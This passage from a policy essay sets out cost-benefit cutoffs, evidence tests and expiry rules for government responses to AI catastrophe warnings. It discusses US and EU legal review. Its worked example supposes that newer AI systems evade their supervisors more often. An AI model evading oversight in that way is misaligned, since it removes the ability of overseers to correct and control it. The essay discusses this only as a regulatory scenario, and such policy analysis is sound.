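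It is more practical to limit the total risk reduction that a regulator turns down. Suppose officials add up the risk reductions from measures that cost less than $10 billion each, are worth their cost and fail only because of the margin. When the year's total reaches 1 in 100,000, they must reconsider all these measures without the margin. Twenty of the $1 billion measures would reach the limit. Together they would cost $20 billion and be worth $34 billion, so the government would adopt them.

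Only warnings with a stated mechanism should count towards the total. Otherwise, someone could use up the budget by submitting 100,000 invented warnings, each with a claimed probability of one in ten billion. To keep the total, officials also have to estimate the benefits of measures they reject, which takes some of the time that a cutoff was supposed to save. The budget excludes larger measures because each one deserves its own published decision.

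### When a response expires

An expiry date on an AI restriction makes the government look at the evidence again. The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth can triple in a month and fall to almost zero a week later, and the case for an AI restriction could also change quickly. Without an expiry date, officials may keep an emergency power because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it.

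But developers can wait out a short restriction, or spend the time lobbying against its renewal. The restriction may also expire just when the danger is greatest. Officials should therefore be able to renew it, but the rule has to state what they must prove to do so.

Suppose the shutdown costs $125 billion a month. A risk reduction of only 1.25 in 10,000 would justify one month on its own. Officials who expected the shutdown to lower the risk by 2.9 in 10,000 could count that same reduction every month and keep renewing the shutdown for two years, even though the full cost of $3 trillion would require a reduction ten times as large. To prevent this, officials should have to show that each renewal would reduce the risk beyond what they have already claimed.

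This condition has a drawback. If a shutdown protected people only once it was complete, paying for the last month could make sense whatever the earlier months had cost, but the rule might forbid it. A government could reduce this problem by approving the whole period at the start, with an early review that could end the shutdown.

### A complete rule

These choices can be combined as follows:

| Response | Minimum reduction in risk | Evidence needed | Who decides | Expires after |
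|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 1 in 1 million | Stated mechanism | Regulator | One year |
| Training hold | 1 in 10,000 | Mechanism, repeatable measurement and independent review | Regulator | 90 days |
| Shutdown | 3 in 1,000 | Mechanism, repeatable measurement and independent review | Congress | Two years, with a review after six months |

Officials would apply it in this order:

1. Check whether the warning meets the evidence requirement for the response.
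2. Estimate a range for the incremental probability and use its average.
3. Compare the average with the cutoff.
4. If several responses pass, choose a more expensive one only if the further reduction in risk is worth the extra cost.
5. Add any small measure that fails only because of the margin to the yearly total.

The cutoffs assume a catastrophe that kills all Americans, so they would be ten times as high for one that killed a tenth of them. Claims about future lives do not lower the cutoffs.

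Officials use the average estimate because using the top of the range would favour the risks they understand least. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) warns that basing decisions on the extremes of a distribution instead of its mean will typically waste scarce resources. For a catastrophe, the average already gives considerable weight to the high estimates.

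### Two warnings under the rule

Suppose independent reviewers confirm that AI systems now do most of the work of designing their successors, and that newer systems evade their supervisors more often. As in the earlier example, officials raise their estimate of the risk from 1% to 2.9% and expect a response to lower it by 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The table considers each response separately and assumes that no cheaper one could achieve the same reduction.

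| Response | Cutoffs ten times higher | Cutoffs as proposed | Cutoffs ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Training hold | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Shutdown | Fails | Fails | Fails by about 2% |

Raising the cutoffs tenfold blocks a training hold that costs $100 billion and has benefits of almost $1 trillion. Lowering them tenfold has the same effect as capping the loss at ten times the value of living Americans and keeping the 3.4-fold margin. The shutdown would then have to reduce the probability of catastrophe by 3 in 10,000, and it falls just short. If the government still counted only living Americans, the lower cutoffs would be below the break-even probabilities, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the shutdown by a wide margin.

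Suppose an anonymous letter-writer claims that AI has a one-in-ten-billion chance of ending humanity, that closing every large computing cluster would eliminate that risk, and that 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. If those lives are counted, the shutdown would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Under the rule, the letter does not justify even the reporting duty, because its writer gives no mechanism. If he gave one, the reduction would still be 10,000 times too small for the reporting duty and 30 million times too small for the shutdown. Moving the cutoffs tenfold in either direction would not change either result. The writer could claim a higher probability, but officials make their own estimate, and his claim alone gives them little reason to raise it.

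The rule is therefore much better at rejecting Pascalian claims than at settling serious ones. For the well-supported warning, the result depends as much on the estimates as on the cutoffs. If officials thought the training hold would remove 1/300 of the risk instead of 1/100, the reduction would be 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the hold would narrowly fail.

### White House review

An American regulator would usually have to defend the rule to the White House before any court reviewed it. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews significant regulations and their cost-benefit analyses. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires agencies that used to be independent of this process to submit their drafts too, unless they have an explicit exemption. A new AI commission would probably have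 to do the same. The review could stop a regulator from exaggerating a risk, but it also gives companies another place to lobby.

OMB revised its 2003 guidance for these analyses, Circular A-4, in 2023. It rescinded the revision in early 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Under that version, agencies should focus on benefits and costs to people in the United States and report effects abroad separately, which supports basing the cutoffs on American lives.

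OMB's 2003 guidance is less helpful about catastrophes. In a report to Congress, OMB (2003) said that one of the guidance's main features was formal probability analysis of rules with an impact of more than a billion dollars. The training hold and the shutdown would both qualify, but nobody can produce reliable probabilities for them. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls this a major blind spot. Cost-benefit analysis works well when analysts can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence, and the 2003 guidance is vague about what to do when they can't. Decision theorists have made progress since then but haven't agreed on a method for uncertain catastrophes.

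A regulator could fill the gap with break-even analysis, which staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe as a common way to handle a cost or benefit that is difficult to quantify. The regulator would have to show only that a training hold probably lowers the risk by more than 1 in 10,000, not that it lowers it by exactly 2.9 in 10,000. Sandin and colleagues make the same point about de minimis rules, which require officials to know whether a probability is above or below a line but not its exact value. This helps when the whole plausible range lies on one side of the cutoff, but it helps very little when experts disagree about which side the risk is on, as they often do about AI.

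### Review by American courts

Courts can strike down an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on this standard is the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The government had required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and expected airbags in about 60% of new cars. Carmakers instead planned to put automatic belts in nearly all of them, mostly belts that people could easily detach. Regulators then dropped the requirement because they were no longer sure it would save many lives.

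The Court ruled against them because they had not even considered requiring airbags alone and could not justify the decision merely by pointing to "substantial uncertainty". An agency must examine the relevant evidence, consider the obvious alternatives and explain how the facts led to its choice.

To pass this kind of review, an AI regulator would need to publish the mechanism, measurements, reviewers' criticisms and range of estimates behind a training hold. It would also have to explain why a cheaper measure, such as an outside audit, would not be enough. The evidence test and the comparison between responses would produce most of this record. Courts also tend to defer to agencies on predictions at the frontiers of science, as the Supreme Court did in another 1983 case, about nuclear waste storage.

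The same standard can apply to a regulator that does nothing. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency had to say whether the uncertainty was too great for it to make a reasoned judgement, not just that some uncertainty remained. An AI regulator that dismissed a formal request for a rule should therefore explain which part of the test the warning failed. Stating only that the probability is below the cutoff might not be enough.

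A regulator needs legal authority for its cutoff, however well it explains it. In the benzene case, the Supreme Court required a finding of significant risk because it read the statute as requiring one, and a cutoff for AI would similarly depend on what Congress had written. In 2022 the Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. A $3 trillion shutdown is certainly such a decision, so the rule leaves it to Congress. Courts do not review legislation under the *State Farm* standard, but they can strike it down if it is unconstitutional.

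An agency would have almost no defense for a shutdown based on the unsupported letter. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court remarked that it would not even be rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in benefits. The shutdown would cost $3 trillion, and its benefit to living Americans would be $340,000.

### Proportionality in Europe

European Union courts require a measure to be proportionate, which means that it must be capable of achieving a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose excessive burdens compared with that aim. When lawmakers make complex political and scientific choices, judges usually intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

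A training hold that applied only in Europe might fail the capability test, because developers elsewhere could continue training. It might fail the necessity test if audits would reduce the risk as much. The rule already requires officials to consider both points, but it is less useful for deciding whether a burden is excessive, because European judges do not have to convert rights and economic losses into a single sum.

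The evidence test has firmer support. In 2002 a European court upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals to make them grow faster. Its manufacturer, Pfizer, argued that nobody had proved the drug made human infections harder to treat. The court allowed the ban without full proof, but said that regulators could not act on a purely hypothetical risk and had to carry out a scientific assessment first. Sandin and colleagues cite a similar condition that European leaders endorsed in Nice in 2000, which requires officials to at least identify a possible harm before taking precautions. The well-supported warning would meet that condition, unlike the anonymous letter.

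European policy also favours expiry dates. Under the European Commission's 2000 statement on precaution, measures should be proportionate and consistent, and officials should review them as new evidence arrives.

### Whether the line is arbitrary

A critic can point out that no evidence favours requiring a reduction of 1 in 10,000 for the training hold over one of 1 in 9,000, but the same is true of the exact number chosen for a speed limit or a voting age. A regulator has to defend roughly where the cutoff sits, and it can do so using the cost of the response, the number of people at risk and the value that the government already places on a life. These put the break-even probability for the training hold at about 1 in 34,000.

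The exact margin often makes no difference. For the well-supported warning, the training hold passes with any margin up to nearly ten, and the shutdown fails even with no margin. Publishing the cutoff in advance also stops officials from moving it once they know which answer they want. Without a published cutoff, each official would still apply one, but nobody else could see what it was.

This answer is weakest for cases close to the cutoff. The rule would reject a training hold that lowered the risk by 0.99 in 10,000, worth $337 billion, but allow one that lowered it by 1.01 in 10,000, worth $343 billion. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, so chance or the choice of experts could determine whether a hold is allowed. The 3.4-fold margin also results only from choosing a round number for the cutoff, and a regulator could argue equally well for a margin of two or five.

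A regulator also cannot prove that Americans now alive are the right people to count. If it counted everyone in the world at the same value, the well-supported warning would easily justify the shutdown. Officials can reply that Congress or the White House told them whom to count. That is a good answer in court, but it would not satisfy a foreigner who faced the same danger.
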